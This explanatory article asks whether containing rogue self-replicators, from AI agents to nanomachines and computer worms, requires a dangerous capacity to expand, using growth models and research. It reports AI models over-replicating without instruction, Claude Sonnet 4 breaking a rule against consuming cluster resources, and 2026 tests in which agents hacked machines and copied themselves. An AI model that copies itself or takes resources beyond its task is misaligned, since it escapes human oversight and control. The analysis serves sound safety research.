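# Does containing rogue replicators require a dangerous capacity to expand?

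## Why might stopping rogue replicators endanger those who stop them?

A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself, such as a bacterium, a computer worm or an AI agent that starts further instances of itself on other machines. A rogue replicator is an agent or system that copies itself and gathers resources without accepting the limits that others keep. The restrained majority are the agents, or the societies that run them, that limit their own copying and growth and want those limits to last. A rogue replicator may outgrow them because it ignores the limits. To stop it, the majority may have to keep a capacity for fast copying, industry or force of its own. The majority then has reason to be nervous about whoever controls that capacity, because they could use it to expand at short notice.

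AI models of 2024 and 2025 already differed in how many copies of themselves they made when nobody set a number. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of an online service on a cluster of machines. Each model had to keep the service's response time below 50 milliseconds as the number of requests rose and fell. It could start extra copies of itself with a single command, but nobody told it to. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen-2.5-72b both finished the job in all ten attempts. Claude made 20 copies in total and never more than the job required, while Qwen made 66 and exceeded what the job required every time.

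The researchers then ran four models under an added rule that forbade them to consume the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying, and o4-mini made two copies in ten attempts. Claude Sonnet 4 broke the rule and kept copying as before, but no more than the job needed. Qwen3-32b, with its reasoning mode off, made 35 copies and exceeded that need in seven of ten attempts. The result is a small example of the restrained majority's situation, since three of the four models stayed within what the job needed and one did not.

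This is only a small-scale case. The surplus copies ran on a test cluster that the agents had permission to use, and nobody had to hunt them down. Zhang and colleagues also found a marked tendency to copy too much in more than half of the 21 models they tested, so the argument has to assume a world in which most agents restrain themselves. A rogue that someone would have to chase also needs further skills. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, who built the RepliBench tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, list four: obtaining resources, copying the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) out of its developer's control, installing itself on new computers, and staying there for long periods. Their 2025 judgment, which does not cover later models, was that the five leading models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication but succeeded at many of the component tasks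 and were improving fast.

### The argument in five premises

Imagine a network of a hundred agents. Ninety-nine stop copying themselves once they have enough copies for their work. One does not stop, and it has all four of the skills just listed. The case for thinking that the ninety-nine are in danger both from the rogue and from their own answer to it goes like this:

1. Left alone, the rogue grows exponentially.
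2. Containing it takes force matched to its size.
3. The majority must have that force standing, or be able to produce it quickly.
4. Capacity of this kind can also serve to expand.
5. Holding it alarms others, or erodes the restraint of those who hold it.

If all five premises are true, the majority must either let the rogue grow or take on a danger that it creates itself. Stopping the rogue may still be the right choice, since leaving it alone may well be more dangerous. The conclusion no longer follows if any one premise is false, so it is worth asking what would make each one false.

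In exponential growth, each copy produces new copies at a steady rate, so the population doubles in a fixed time. If the rogue in the example doubles every day, it numbers 128 after a week and has overtaken the ninety-nine. Its growth would slow if it ran short of something it needs. An agent that rents its computers can double its numbers only as often as it doubles its income, and a worm that infects one type of vulnerable machine slows down as uninfected machines become scarce. Every real population reaches a limit eventually, but the limit matters here only if it comes within the response delay, the time from the rogue's first copy to the first effective action against it.

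How much force the majority needs at that point depends on the removal law, which is the assumed relation between the size of the police, the size of the rogue population and the rate at which the police remove rogues. If each police agent can remove at most ten rogues a day, then clearing a rogue population a thousand times larger in the same time takes a police a thousand times larger. This doesn't hold when one action reaches many copies at once. A patch that closes the hole through which a worm spreads takes the same work to write whether the worm has ten copies or ten million (people still have to install it, but that effort grows with the number of machines, not worms). An agent that runs on a company's hosted model loses all its copies if the company finds and closes its accounts. Both are examples of habitat denial, which means slowing a rogue by securing the machines, materials,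 money or services it needs, without hunting it.

The majority needs to be ready because of the delay. It can keep a standing force, meaning policing capacity that exists before a rogue appears, or surge capacity, meaning the ability to multiply policing capacity quickly by copying, production or mobilization once someone finds a rogue. It would need neither against a rogue that is slow or that its neighbors notice within the first few doublings, because it could deal with that rogue using what it already has. The fastest surge might come from a counter-replicator, a policing program or machine that copies itself in order to find, displace or remove rogues, but this is also the kind of police most similar to a rogue.

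Whether the capacity to contain rogues can also be used to expand depends on what it consists of. A factory that can make a million police robots could presumably make a million other robots, and agents skilled at evicting programs from other people's machines could evict legitimate ones too. A stock of patches or locks is much less useful for conquest, and if such tools were enough to contain a rogue, the premise that containment requires a capacity to expand would be false. Outsiders must also be able to tell defensive capacity from offensive capacity (the problem of distinguishability), and they will fear even a harmless police force if they cannot check that it is harmless.

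That fright can start a security dilemma, in which one party's efforts to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind. If one of the ninety-nine builds a reserve, the other ninety-eight may each build one too. A reserve can also corrupt its holder, even if no outsider is alarmed. An agent that practices rapid copying for emergencies may come to do it for lesser reasons, or the part of a society that runs the reserve may gain a stake in its growth. A critic of the premise has to show how to prevent both dangers, perhaps with inspections that reassure the neighbors and with rules or values that repeated practice won't erode.

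Much of the dispute is therefore about how large a force is needed to contain the rogue. If a dozen police agents can do it, there is hardly a dilemma, because nobody fears a force that small. The dilemma becomes serious when containment requires a force comparable in size to the whole majority.

### Races that everyone would like to end, and one party that would not

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a similar predicament in more general terms in a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* He now works on the character of Claude at the AI company Anthropic, according to Forethought, a research group that has interviewed him about the talk. Carlsmith starts from the premise that power wins competitions and is not the same as goodness, so every chance to trade some goodness for power may favor whoever takes it. He asks whether good values would still lose ground if people had already learned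 to make AI systems pursue the values they intend.

One possible danger is a race that leaves every participant worse off. Two states might build up arsenals because they fear each other, though both would rather have smaller arsenals and save the money. Several parties might rush to colonize space and burn resources for speed, though all of them would rather go slower. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about these cases because nobody wants the race for its own sake. The remedy is an agreement that each side can trust the others to keep. This is hard to get in practice, but better technology may make it easier.

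He thinks a harder problem arises where the strategy-stealing assumption fails. The name comes from game theory. In certain symmetric games where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first could make any move and then play that strategy himself. Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applied the idea to AI. Whatever an AI with alien goals could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could do something analogous and gain about as much. A utilitarian and a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would then compete in the same way and differ only in how they used their winnings. Christiano meant this as an assumption for the sake of argument. Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, objected that people may be unable to understand a subtle strategy and so unable to copy it. Christiano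 replied that the AI working for them would be pursuing a goal as broad as acquiring flexible influence for its user, rather than following a narrow instruction.

The assumption is doubtful for a restrained majority, because its members could steal the rogue's strategy only by copying themselves without limit, which would mean giving up their restraint. Carlsmith lists other handicaps that come from one's values, including a refusal to lie or steal, a duty to protect frail biological humans, and a habit of stopping to reflect. His interviewer at Forethought imagined a society of gardeners beside an industrial swarm that cares only about growth, and suggested that sensible gardeners would industrialize until they had secured some territory, then return to gardening. This is close to a proposal for surge capacity. Carlsmith replied that this approach sometimes works, but that the most competitive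 strategy may use up what the gardeners wanted to keep, or involve doing things they think are wrong.

The extreme case is an agent with what he calls locust-like values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It would burn a whole galaxy to travel one percent faster to the next. Even the paperclip machine would consider this a waste of matter it could turn into paperclips, so it would gladly sign a treaty against the practice, but the locust-like agent would have no reason to sign.

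The same holds for weapons. A disarmament treaty works because each side sees its arms as a burden and gains by shedding them. An agent that likes arming would lose something it wants and get nothing from mutual disarmament. The majority could offer compensation, but a locust would want resources, which it would use for more growth. Setting a good example doesn't help either; Carlsmith compares it to cooperating with a program that always defects. He argues that if space warfare does not favor the defender, and a small defensive stock therefore cannot hold off such an opponent, the majority has to keep building weapons for as long as the opponent does.

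Not all of this applies to rogue replicators in general, because a replicator counts as rogue for what it does, whatever its values. Like a locust, a runaway program with a faulty stopping rule cannot sign a treaty, but it will not build more weapons in response to a larger police force, which makes it a much easier opponent. Carlsmith also concedes that he is cheating a little by choosing values that rule out agreement, since the processes that actually produce new agents may never arrive at them. But he sees some pressure toward those values, because an agent that begins to value growth for its own sake may gain an edge over agents that value it only as a means. In the interview he said that he had come to dislike the word "locust," which suggests a pest and an enemy, and that he would want bargains to include as many such agents as possible. That seems right for agents that value other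 things besides growth, because they have something to trade.

In the pure case, the remaining option is prevention. Creating such agents must be forbidden, or someone must stop them before they grow too strong. Carlsmith says enforcement could include limits on reproduction, growth, space settlement, technical progress and the build-up of military power. He compares such enforcement to Cronus swallowing his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. He is not sure it is feasible, since it requires great foresight and must survive conflict within the enforcing order and slow drift in that order's values. Those who set up such controls may get tyranny instead of what they intended, or a stagnant world in which incumbents squash every newcomer. Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures probably require considerable constraint on competition, at least where locust-like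 values are concerned.

Very little force would be needed to act while a rogue is small or does not yet exist. But to stop rogues from ever appearing, the majority has to watch everyone who might make one, and nearly all of those people are its own law-abiding members. Waiting until a rogue appears avoids this surveillance but requires more force later, and it is not obvious which is easier to live with.

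The opposing view is that technology may reach defense dominance, a state in which protecting something takes fewer resources than taking or destroying it. A distributed, self-limiting order could then defend itself without a large police force. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler has argued a version of this view. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defense dominates in space conflict at perhaps 80 percent, and estimated on that basis that leaving locusts entirely unchecked would lose about a fifth of the future's value.

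## How much force does containment need, and how soon?

Containment could take a dozen police agents or a million, depending mainly on how long the rogue replicates before anyone acts and how many rogues each police agent can remove. A small model, made for this reference, illustrates this. Its numbers are round ones chosen for easy arithmetic, not measurements of any real rogue.

Suppose a rogue starts with R0 copies and doubles every D days. When the response begins, it has

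R1 = R0 · 2^(delay/D)

copies, and it grows at the rate r = ln 2 / D, or about 0.69 divided by the doubling time. The examples below use a rogue that starts with ten copies and doubles every two days. Its growth rate is then about 0.35 per day, so a population of 1,000 is adding copies at a rate of about 350 a day. After a response delay of 20 days the rogue has 10,240 copies, and after 40 days it has about 10.5 million. The model takes the delay as given, although real delays vary a great deal.

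### Police with a daily quota

Suppose each police unit removes c rogues a day, however many rogues there are. Call this removal law the quota law. It fits work in which every rogue takes about the same effort, such as visiting infected machines and cleaning them one at a time. The police may also grow, at a rate s. If they start with P0 units, then t days into the campaign the rogue population R is changing at the rate

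dR/dt = rR − c · P0 · e^(st).

Early removals are worth more than late ones, because a rogue removed on the first day leaves no descendants. By day t, each first-day rogue would have become e^(rt) rogues, so a removal on day t does only as much good as e^(−rt) removals on the first day. Add up all the removals the police will ever make, discounted in this way, and the total is c · P0 / (r − s), provided the police grow more slowly than the rogue. The rogue dies out only if this total exceeds the number of copies that existed on the first day. The majority therefore needs

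P0 > (r − s) · R1 / c.

If each police unit removes one rogue a day and the delay is 20 days, the majority needs about 3,550 units when the police do not grow, and about 1,775 when they grow at half the rogue's rate. Without growth, doubling the delay to 40 days multiplies the force needed by 1,024, to about 3.63 million units.

A police force ten percent above the minimum clears the rogue in about seven days, and one at twice the minimum clears it in two. A force below the minimum slows the rogue for a while but fails to contain it.

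The formula also shows that a moderate capacity to surge reduces the initial force needed only as much as a few days of extra warning would. Police that grow at half the rogue's rate can start with half as many units as police that don't grow, but responding one doubling time earlier, which here means two days, would also halve the number needed. Growing at nine tenths of the rogue's rate cuts the initial force to a tenth, as would responding about six and a half days earlier.

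If the police grow exactly as fast as the rogue, the discounted total has no limit, so in theory even a tiny force eventually wins. But a hundred units facing 10,240 rogues would need about 102 days, or 51 doublings of the rogue. The rogue population would reach about 270 quadrillion before declining, and the police would be almost as numerous by the end of the campaign, but no network has room for either population.

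Police replicators do much better if they grow faster than the rogue. If they double every day, twice as often as the rogue, 100 of them can clear 10,240 rogues in a little over ten days. By then they number about 133,000, and the majority has to trust a force that copies itself faster than the rogue did.

The same arithmetic applies to the earlier network of a hundred agents, where the number of rogues doubled every day. Suppose all ninety-nine restrained agents each remove one rogue a day. They win if they start after seven days but not after eight. If each could remove ten rogues a day, they could start only three days later and still win.

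### Police whose reach grows with the rogue

The picture changes completely if every rogue runs a constant risk of removal, however many other rogues there are. Call this the constant-risk law. If each police unit adds k to a rogue's daily risk, then P units remove k · P · R rogues a day, and

dR/dt = (r − kP) · R.

The rogue shrinks whenever P is greater than r/k, whatever its size. If each unit adds a risk of 1 percent a day, 35 units are enough against ten rogues or ten million. A longer delay means more damage and a longer campaign, but it does not require a larger force.

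This is often too optimistic. Under the law, each police unit removes about 100 rogues a day when 10,240 are at large, and about 105,000 a day when 10.5 million are. That is reasonable for closing rogues' accounts, but not for anything that requires dealing with rogues one by one.

Immunologists have observed both laws. Neutrophils are white blood cells that kill bacteria. In laboratory suspensions, the outcome depends on the number of neutrophils per milliliter, regardless of the number of bacteria. The review *Neutrophil-Mediated Phagocytosis of Staphylococcus aureus* reports a critical concentration of 300,000 to 400,000 neutrophils per milliliter for killing *Staphylococcus epidermidis*, a common skin bacterium. This is the constant-risk law, and the critical concentration is r/k.

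Mice show its limits. As *Towards modeling phage therapy* recounts, Drusano and colleagues put increasing doses of bacteria into the thighs or lungs of mice and found a density above which the infection grew out of control. The explanation offered there is saturation. A neutrophil can kill only so many bacteria in a given time, so when bacteria are scarce the killing follows the constant-risk law, and when they are plentiful each neutrophil works at its maximum, which is the quota law. If h is the bacterial density at which a neutrophil kills at half its maximum rate, N neutrophils can hold an infection only while the bacteria stay below

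h · (kN/r − 1).

Police could easily have the same limitation. Suppose each unit adds 1 percent to every rogue's daily risk of removal while rogues are few, but can never remove more than one rogue a day. A force of 100 units then contains the rogue if it starts work before there are about 190 copies, a number that the first ten copies reach in about eight and a half days. If the force starts a day or two later, it fails. Most real police probably have a similar limit, in which case a small standing force is enough only if it also acts early. The threshold may also be hard to know in advance. The review of neutrophil research reports that the highest concentration of *Staphylococcus aureus* a patient could bear varied by orders of magnitude between patients.

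### Slowing the rogue

Habitat denial lowers r itself. Suppose the majority has secured enough machines and accounts beforehand that the rogue doubles every four days instead of every two. After 20 days there are 320 rogues, and under the quota law about 55 police units can deal with them, compared with 3,550 if the rogue doubles every two days. Slower growth helps in two ways. There are 1/32 as many rogues when the police arrive, and each one produces new copies at half the rate. If the majority secures the machines only when the police arrive, it gets just the second benefit and needs about 1,775 units.

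The table gives the approximate force needed under the quota law when each unit removes one rogue a day. The rogue sizes and every column except the last are based on a doubling time of two days.

| Response delay | Size of the rogue | Police of fixed size | Police growing at half the rogue's rate | Police of fixed size, rogue slowed to four-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 320 | 111 | 55 | 10 |
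| 20 days | 10,240 | 3,550 | 1,775 | 55 |
| 30 days | 327,680 | 113,600 | 56,800 | 314 |
| 40 days | 10.5 million | 3.63 million | 1.82 million | 1,775 |

Denial can also limit how large the rogue grows. If only 5,000 machines are open to it, and its growth slows in proportion to the share it has already taken, it never adds more than about 433 copies a day. A police force that can remove more than that a day will win however late it starts. But the limit has to be low to help much, because with ten million open machines the police would need about 870,000 units.

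Surge capacity is therefore necessary only under the quota law, and only when the delay covers many doublings and the rogue still has room to grow. The majority would then have to keep an enormous standing force or be able to produce one almost as fast as the rogue grows. Under the constant-risk law, a standing force of fixed size is enough. Good habitat denial can keep the required force manageable even under the quota law. The model leaves out the chance that police units defect, which is a particular concern with large forces.

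### Estimates for molecular replicators

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was the earliest detailed attempt to work out these quantities for a physical replicator, in this case a nanotechnological machine built atom by atom. Drexler had warned in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that tough self-copying machines of this kind could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days, which became known as the gray goo problem. Ecophagy is Freitas's word for eating the environment. Nobody has built a replicator like this, so his figures come from design sketches and basic physics.

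He estimates that the smallest plausible replicator would have about 70 million atoms and take about 100 seconds to copy itself. The fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes. With ideal spacing and nothing to slow it, a single replicator could then turn the world's living matter into replicators and waste in about 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours.

Travel time and a shortage of sulfur would slow rogue replicators. Drifting at the speed of the wind, they would need about a month to cover the Earth from one release site, but only 40 minutes from a million evenly spread sites. The published designs also use sulfur, which is scarce in living matter, and waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower. A better design might avoid the sulfur shortage.

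Heat is harder to avoid, because Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of replicator releases about 100 megajoules. A population that eats too fast would warm the planet and eventually boil or burn its own food. Replicators that added only about 4°C to global temperatures, which he took to be near the threshold for immediate detection, would need about 20 months to finish. Faster ones would warm the planet more and be detected sooner. Far more efficient designs, if they are possible, could finish the last doubling in about 1,000 seconds without boiling the water around them, but Freitas knew of no design close to that efficient.

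The heat limit delays the rogue replicators but does not keep their total mass small. In one of his cases, replicators that copy themselves every 100 seconds grow freely until they have warmed the Earth's surface to 27°C, and then need about seven months for the last 17 doublings. By the time the limit slows them, they have consumed only 0.001 percent of all living matter, but they weigh 50 million tonnes. By his growth formula, they could reach that mass in under two hours if they were already spread out. Months of warning would be of little use to a police force that cannot handle that many replicators.

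Freitas's formula for the number of defenders needed is the quota law in another form. Defenders that do not copy themselves can hold a rogue population constant if their mass is at least a certain fraction of the rogues' mass. That fraction is the time a defender takes to find and disable one rogue, divided by the time a rogue takes to copy itself. If a defender takes one second and a rogue takes 100, the defenders need 1 percent of the rogues' mass, or 500,000 tonnes in the case just described.

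He expects the ratio to be small, since wrecking a complex machine usually takes less than building one, and a small bomb can destroy a large bomb factory. Defenders can also concentrate on attack, while the rogues have to copy themselves and hide or fight at the same time. Once an attacker stops copying itself and turns to destruction, advance preparation is the only advantage the defense fully keeps. The time per rogue also includes finding it, which presumably takes longer as rogues become scarce, so defenders that destroy rogues quickly when there are many may be slow to find the last few.

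### A net around the Earth

The most dangerous case in the paper is what Freitas calls gray dust, airborne replicators that build themselves from gases in the air and run on sunlight. The smallest version that could survive ultraviolet light long enough to spread would copy itself about every 2,750 seconds. Starting from one replicator, and ignoring the time it takes to spread, the dust would block 1 percent of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after two days. Instruments of the time could detect the 1 percent loss, but that would leave only about three and a half hours to respond. Freitas suggests that better versions of the dust monitors used in chip factories might detect the replicators when they had reached less than a hundred-millionth of their final mass. By his growth formula, this millionfold gain in sensitivity would lengthen the warning to only about 14 hours.

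Once the dust shaded itself, its growth would slow to a constant rate for about 72 days, until the carbon in the air ran out. Freitas proposes using defensive robots that cannot copy themselves to carry a net above the dust and pull it down through the atmosphere. The net's holes would be too small for the dust to pass through. He would launch 88 kilograms of robots from each of a million sites, about one per town, and their net would sweep the world's air in 24 hours. The fleet would weigh 88,000 tonnes, compared with about 370 million tonnes for the dust at full darkness.

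The defenders can be some 4,000 times lighter than the rogue because a net catches whatever lies in its path, much as the constant-risk law assumes. But each robot's piece of net can hold only about 28 times its average share of the dust. At full darkness the dust produces its own mass every 2,750 seconds, so it could replace itself about 30 times during a 24-hour sweep. That leaves a thin margin if the sweep starts late. Freitas says several sweeps might be necessary, and describes a denser arrangement that would filter the whole atmosphere in about 15 minutes but would need 10,000 times as much net and weigh 44 million tonnes.

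This is a standing force. Its robots can't copy themselves, which removes one obvious way for it to go wrong, but whoever controlled it would still have a million launch sites and a machine that can sweep the entire atmosphere.

Freitas relies on inspection to catch replicators that build up in secret before they attack. He calculates that about 10²¹ tiny monitors could enter and examine every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Together they would fill about 1,000 cubic meters and draw about 10 gigawatts, or 0.1 percent of the power humanity was then generating. They could detect a milligram of hostile machines in a large redwood tree within about a tenth of a second. A tiny police force would be enough after such an early discovery, but only because the monitors, which are also a standing force, would already be in every living thing.

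His recommendations are more modest. He called for an immediate international moratorium on artificial life in hardware, meaning machines that forage and replicate on their own. He also wanted satellites to watch the Earth's surface in infrared for unexplained hot spots, and a long research program on detection and defense.

### Is the shield too dangerous to build?

Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a message to an internet mailing list, thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had too often dealt in generalities, but said he had several concerns. A reply in the same discussion, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, argued that the danger would come earlier and in another form, because states would use the same technology to make superior fighter jets and mass-produce nuclear weapons before anyone fought with microscopic robots. The reply also found Freitas's battle strategies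 too simple for a real arms race. This criticism seems fair, because most of his scenarios give the rogue a fixed design, while a thinking opponent would study the net and change size, or attack the launch sites first.

The technologist Bill Joy objected that such a defensive shield appeared "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it" (quoted in Freitas and Merkle, 2004, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*). Freitas and Merkle reply that attempts to block the technology would fail and would mostly hold back responsible groups working on defense, so a later attacker would face no defense. That is a good argument for having some defense, but it does not address Joy's doubt that the defense would be safe to live with.

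Freitas and Merkle compare the future response to accidents with firefighting, where the response grows with the fire: a kitchen extinguisher for burning grease, trucks for a house, and thousands of firefighters with air tankers for a forest. This is an attractive model of surge capacity, but it does not address Joy's worry, because people are not afraid of the fire engines that protect their houses.

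Freitas and Merkle have a better answer in prevention. They cite a 2004 paper in which Phoenix and Drexler argued that cheap and powerful manufacturing does not require machines that roam and copy themselves, because factories that cannot move or live off natural resources could do the work. Society could then ban the roaming kind without losing much. Freitas and Merkle also quote the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which held that gray goo could never arise by accident, since a designer would have to combine mobility, a protective shell, onboard control, digestive chemistry and a means of fabrication in one small package. The Center still thought someone might do so deliberately, perhaps for blackmail. Freitas and Merkle accept that a ban will not stop everyone, and would add monitoring and defenses put in place beforehand.

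The Lifeboat Foundation, which works on threats to humanity's survival, took up the idea as NanoShield. Michael Vassar and Freitas wrote the proposal in 2006, partly in response to Freitas's earlier analysis, and the foundation's website lists version 0.90.2.13 among its current programs. The foundation announced a fund for the program in January 2008, in *Launch of NanoShield Fund*. The fund's immediate goal was to pay for one theoretical study by Freitas, and the foundation's spokesman said the money would not go to "massive utility fog curtains or orbiting laser platforms" in the near future.

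*A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship" of the Existential Ecophagic Risk* outlined a study costing $10,000 in the first year and $20,000 in the second. Preliminary calculations suggested that machines could build diamond structures atom by atom very reliably at about 80 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, unwanted reactions might put atoms in the wrong places and permanently ruin the copy. A microscopic replicator would have no room for the spare production lines or error checks that could save it.

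If this is right, physical law would deny diamond replicators a habitat in the open, so their growth rate there would be zero and police would not be needed to contain them. People would give up little, because refrigerated factories could still make diamond machinery, including medical robots that work at room temperature. But Freitas's 2000 paper also considers replicators built from the silicon, aluminum and iron in ordinary rock, which the proposed study of diamond chemistry would not cover.

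## Do the police have to copy themselves too?

A small police force can overtake a large rogue population if it copies itself faster than the rogue does. Programmers have released self-copying police against computer worms, and a researcher at RAND has sketched versions to use against AI. But the best-documented runaway AI agents stopped because somebody cleaned the machines they had entered or because their runs ended. Self-copying police seem necessary only where defenders have no other way to get onto the machines the rogue occupies.

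### Vermin and hunters

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American policy research organization, asked what the United States could do alone and at short notice about a rogue AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity or the survival of the government. He considered three options that might work globally, leaving out local measures such as cutting the power to a data center. The three were electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions, a shutdown of the Internet, and AI tools that would spread through networks in pursuit of the rogue AI.

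He describes two such tools, and neither exists. The first, digital vermin, is an idea he credits to his colleague Edward Geist. Vermin would copy themselves onto every computer they could enter and use up its processing time on pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue. This form of habitat denial would not require finding the rogue, but it would also take processing time from the computers' owners.

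Vermin would also have to rewrite themselves to survive on unfamiliar machines while the rogue tried to delete them. Vermeer would ideally give them a kill switch, but he treats it as optional because the rogue might discover and use it, and because surviving might matter more than cleaning up afterwards. Without a switch, though, the majority would have released a second program that copies itself, takes resources and changes as it spreads, and it would be hard to say why that program wasn't a rogue replicator too.

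The second tool, which Vermeer calls hunter/killer AI, would spread to infected machines and remove the rogue from them. It would need to break into computers and stay there, beat an adaptable opponent, and either remain under human control or reliably share human aims. Vermeer assumes the first ability is possible, since a rogue that has it would already exist. He doubts that the other two could be achieved together. A hunter that waits for permission may lose to a rogue that doesn't, and a hunter as independent as the rogue may not obey when the hunt is over. A separate AI could supervise the hunter, but this might restrict it so much that it loses.

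He replies that the hunter would have more resources. A rogue has to break through the defenses of scattered devices to get computing power, whereas the hunter's makers could give it whole data centers. If an AI's strength depends mainly on computing power, this advantage might make up for the controls.

The argument is convincing for work that can happen inside a data center, such as studying captured copies of the rogue or searching network traffic for signs of it. It is weaker for removing the rogue, which has to happen on machines owned by thousands of different people. It also assumes that the rogue has no data center of its own. But if the defenders do have this advantage, they have less reason to let their police copy themselves in the wild, because most of the copies could stay in data centers where someone can count them and turn them off.

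The drawbacks of Vermeer's other two options help explain why anyone would consider hunters. He estimates that a nuclear explosion at the right height would produce a strong electromagnetic pulse over about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Ordinary buildings might still shield many of the computers inside them. Unless the United States had already convinced other countries of its intentions, the attack would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike, and other nuclear powers might retaliate.

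An Internet shutdown would be less destructive, but it would only contain the rogue, and people would then have to find the remaining copies without the Internet. Vermeer suggests trying AI tools first, then a shutdown, and the pulse only as a last resort. The order matters because a shutdown would strand hunters that travel over the network as well as the rogue. He thinks the AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but still highly speculative. He mainly concludes that nothing available is reliable, so governments should concentrate on preventing such a crisis and planning together in advance.

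### Worms sent after worms

Counter-replicators are nearly as old as computer networks. In 1971 Bob Thomas, an engineer at BBN, wrote Creeper, an experimental program that moved between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet, and displayed a taunting message. His colleague Ray Tomlinson made a version that copied itself, then wrote Reaper, which moved through the same network and deleted Creeper. Reaper worked, but its task was easy because the network had only a few dozen computers, both programs came from the same company, and Creeper wasn't designed to resist deletion.

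In August 2003, the Blaster worm began spreading through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a patch in July, but many owners had not yet installed it. About a week later, an unknown programmer released Welchia, which entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to download Microsoft's patch, and restarted the computer. Welchia was programmed to delete itself in 2004.

Welchia did repair many machines, but each copy constantly searched for other machines to enter, and the traffic clogged networks. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in and the intranet of the US Navy and Marine Corps, and in September the State Department's system for screening visa applicants went down for several hours. Administrators treated Welchia as one more infection to remove. They had not agreed to the restarts, and they couldn't easily tell what else it had done to their computers.

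The expiry date was a sensible precaution, but it applied only to the version that contained it. Another version appeared in February 2004, within six months of the first release. It removed a newer worm, Mydoom, and on some Japanese-language machines it also replaced web pages with a political message. A programmer with access to the code could add this second purpose without the program having to evolve.

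Later vigilantes concentrated on badly secured routers, cameras and similar devices. Wifatch, which the security company Symantec described in 2015, disabled remote login on tens of thousands of them and left a message telling owners to change their passwords. Hajime, which appeared in 2016, competed for devices with Mirai, a worm whose operators used infected devices to flood websites with traffic. Hajime blocked the ports that Mirai used and displayed a reassuring note from its anonymous author. But restarting a device removed this protection, and the author could have sent every copy new instructions at any time. A third program, BrickerBot, also practiced habitat denial, but it harmed owners by breaking their vulnerable devices so that no worm could use them.

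Whether a counter-worm can catch up with a worm depends largely on whether it can remove the worm from machines it already holds. The earlier example of a rogue that doubles every two days shows how much this matters. Suppose there are N = 10 million vulnerable machines, and the majority releases one copy of its counter-worm after 20 days, when the rogue has 10,240 copies. Let R be the number of machines the rogue holds, C the number the counter-worm holds, and S the number neither has reached. The rogue spreads at rate r and the counter-worm at rate s.

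If the counter-worm can protect only untouched machines, then

dR/dt = r · R · S/N and dC/dt = s · C · S/N.

When the rogue worm and the counter-worm spread equally fast, the ratio between them never changes. The counter-worm starts with one copy against the rogue's 10,240, so it ends up protecting fewer than 1,000 of the 10 million machines. Doubling its speed raises that to about 800,000. Starting with 100 copies at double speed protects about 7.2 million, which still leaves the rogue with more than a quarter of the network.

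The result is completely different if the counter-worm can also displace the rogue. An infected machine is then as good a target as an untouched one, so that

dC/dt = s · C · (N − C)/N.

The rogue no longer appears in the equation, and it loses however large its head start. A counter-worm that starts from a single copy and spreads as fast as the rogue holds half the machines after about 47 days and 99 percent after about 60. The delay still matters, because the rogue holds more than nine tenths of the network for about two weeks along the way. The majority also ends up with police software on all 10 million machines, which makes its police as large as the rogue ever was.

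Welchia could displace Blaster because Blaster left open the flaw it had used to get in. Mirai shut rivals out of the devices it captured, so a counter-worm that arrives late is back in the first, nearly hopeless case. A capable AI would presumably do the same. Vermeer's vermin also depend on the rogue not having secured its machines against them.

In 2005, David Nicol and Michael Liljenstam proved mathematically that strategies of this kind can be ranked by how well they fight a worm. They also counted the traffic each defense adds to the network. Added traffic was the main harm Welchia did. They thought active defenses might be usable sooner inside networks with a single owner, such as a company or government agency, because entering other people's computers without permission raises legal and ethical problems.

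A 2004 Microsoft update for Windows XP did the most to prevent another Blaster. It switched on the built-in firewall by default, so a newly connected computer no longer accepted unsolicited connections of the type Blaster had used. Nobody had to send police onto those machines, because each owner's software kept the next worm of this type out.

### Agents that somebody could switch off

By 2026, AI agents could complete the whole replication cycle in a test. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Palisade Research, an American lab that studies dangerous AI capabilities, set agents against vulnerable computers. A successful agent broke into a computer and started a working copy there, including a language model to run it. The copy could then attack another target. The models that Black and colleagues evaluated in 2025 had completed only parts of this cycle.

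Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33 percent. Both installed the weights of Qwen, a freely downloadable model, rather than their own. Two Qwen models did copy themselves; the larger succeeded in 6 to 19 percent of attempts and the smaller, newer one in 33 percent. A year earlier, the best success rate was 6 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

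In one run, a Qwen agent spread across four virtual machines in the United States, Canada, Finland and India. The researchers stopped it after two hours and 41 minutes, according to Enterprise DNA, a business training site. A worst-case projection from this run gave 13,000 copies after 12 hours, which implies a doubling time of about 53 minutes. At that rate, the copies could in principle double 27 times in a day, to more than 100 million. Police that arrived a day late would almost certainly face a rogue that had already taken every machine it could use.

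The number of usable machines is therefore crucial, and the projection assumes that the agent never runs short of them. Palisade deliberately made its targets vulnerable, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. The smaller Qwen model also ran on an A100, a data-center processor that most computers lack. An outside expert told Live Science that ordinary hacking and ransomware were probably more urgent problems. The tests measured what agents could do when told to replicate, not how often they would try it unprompted.

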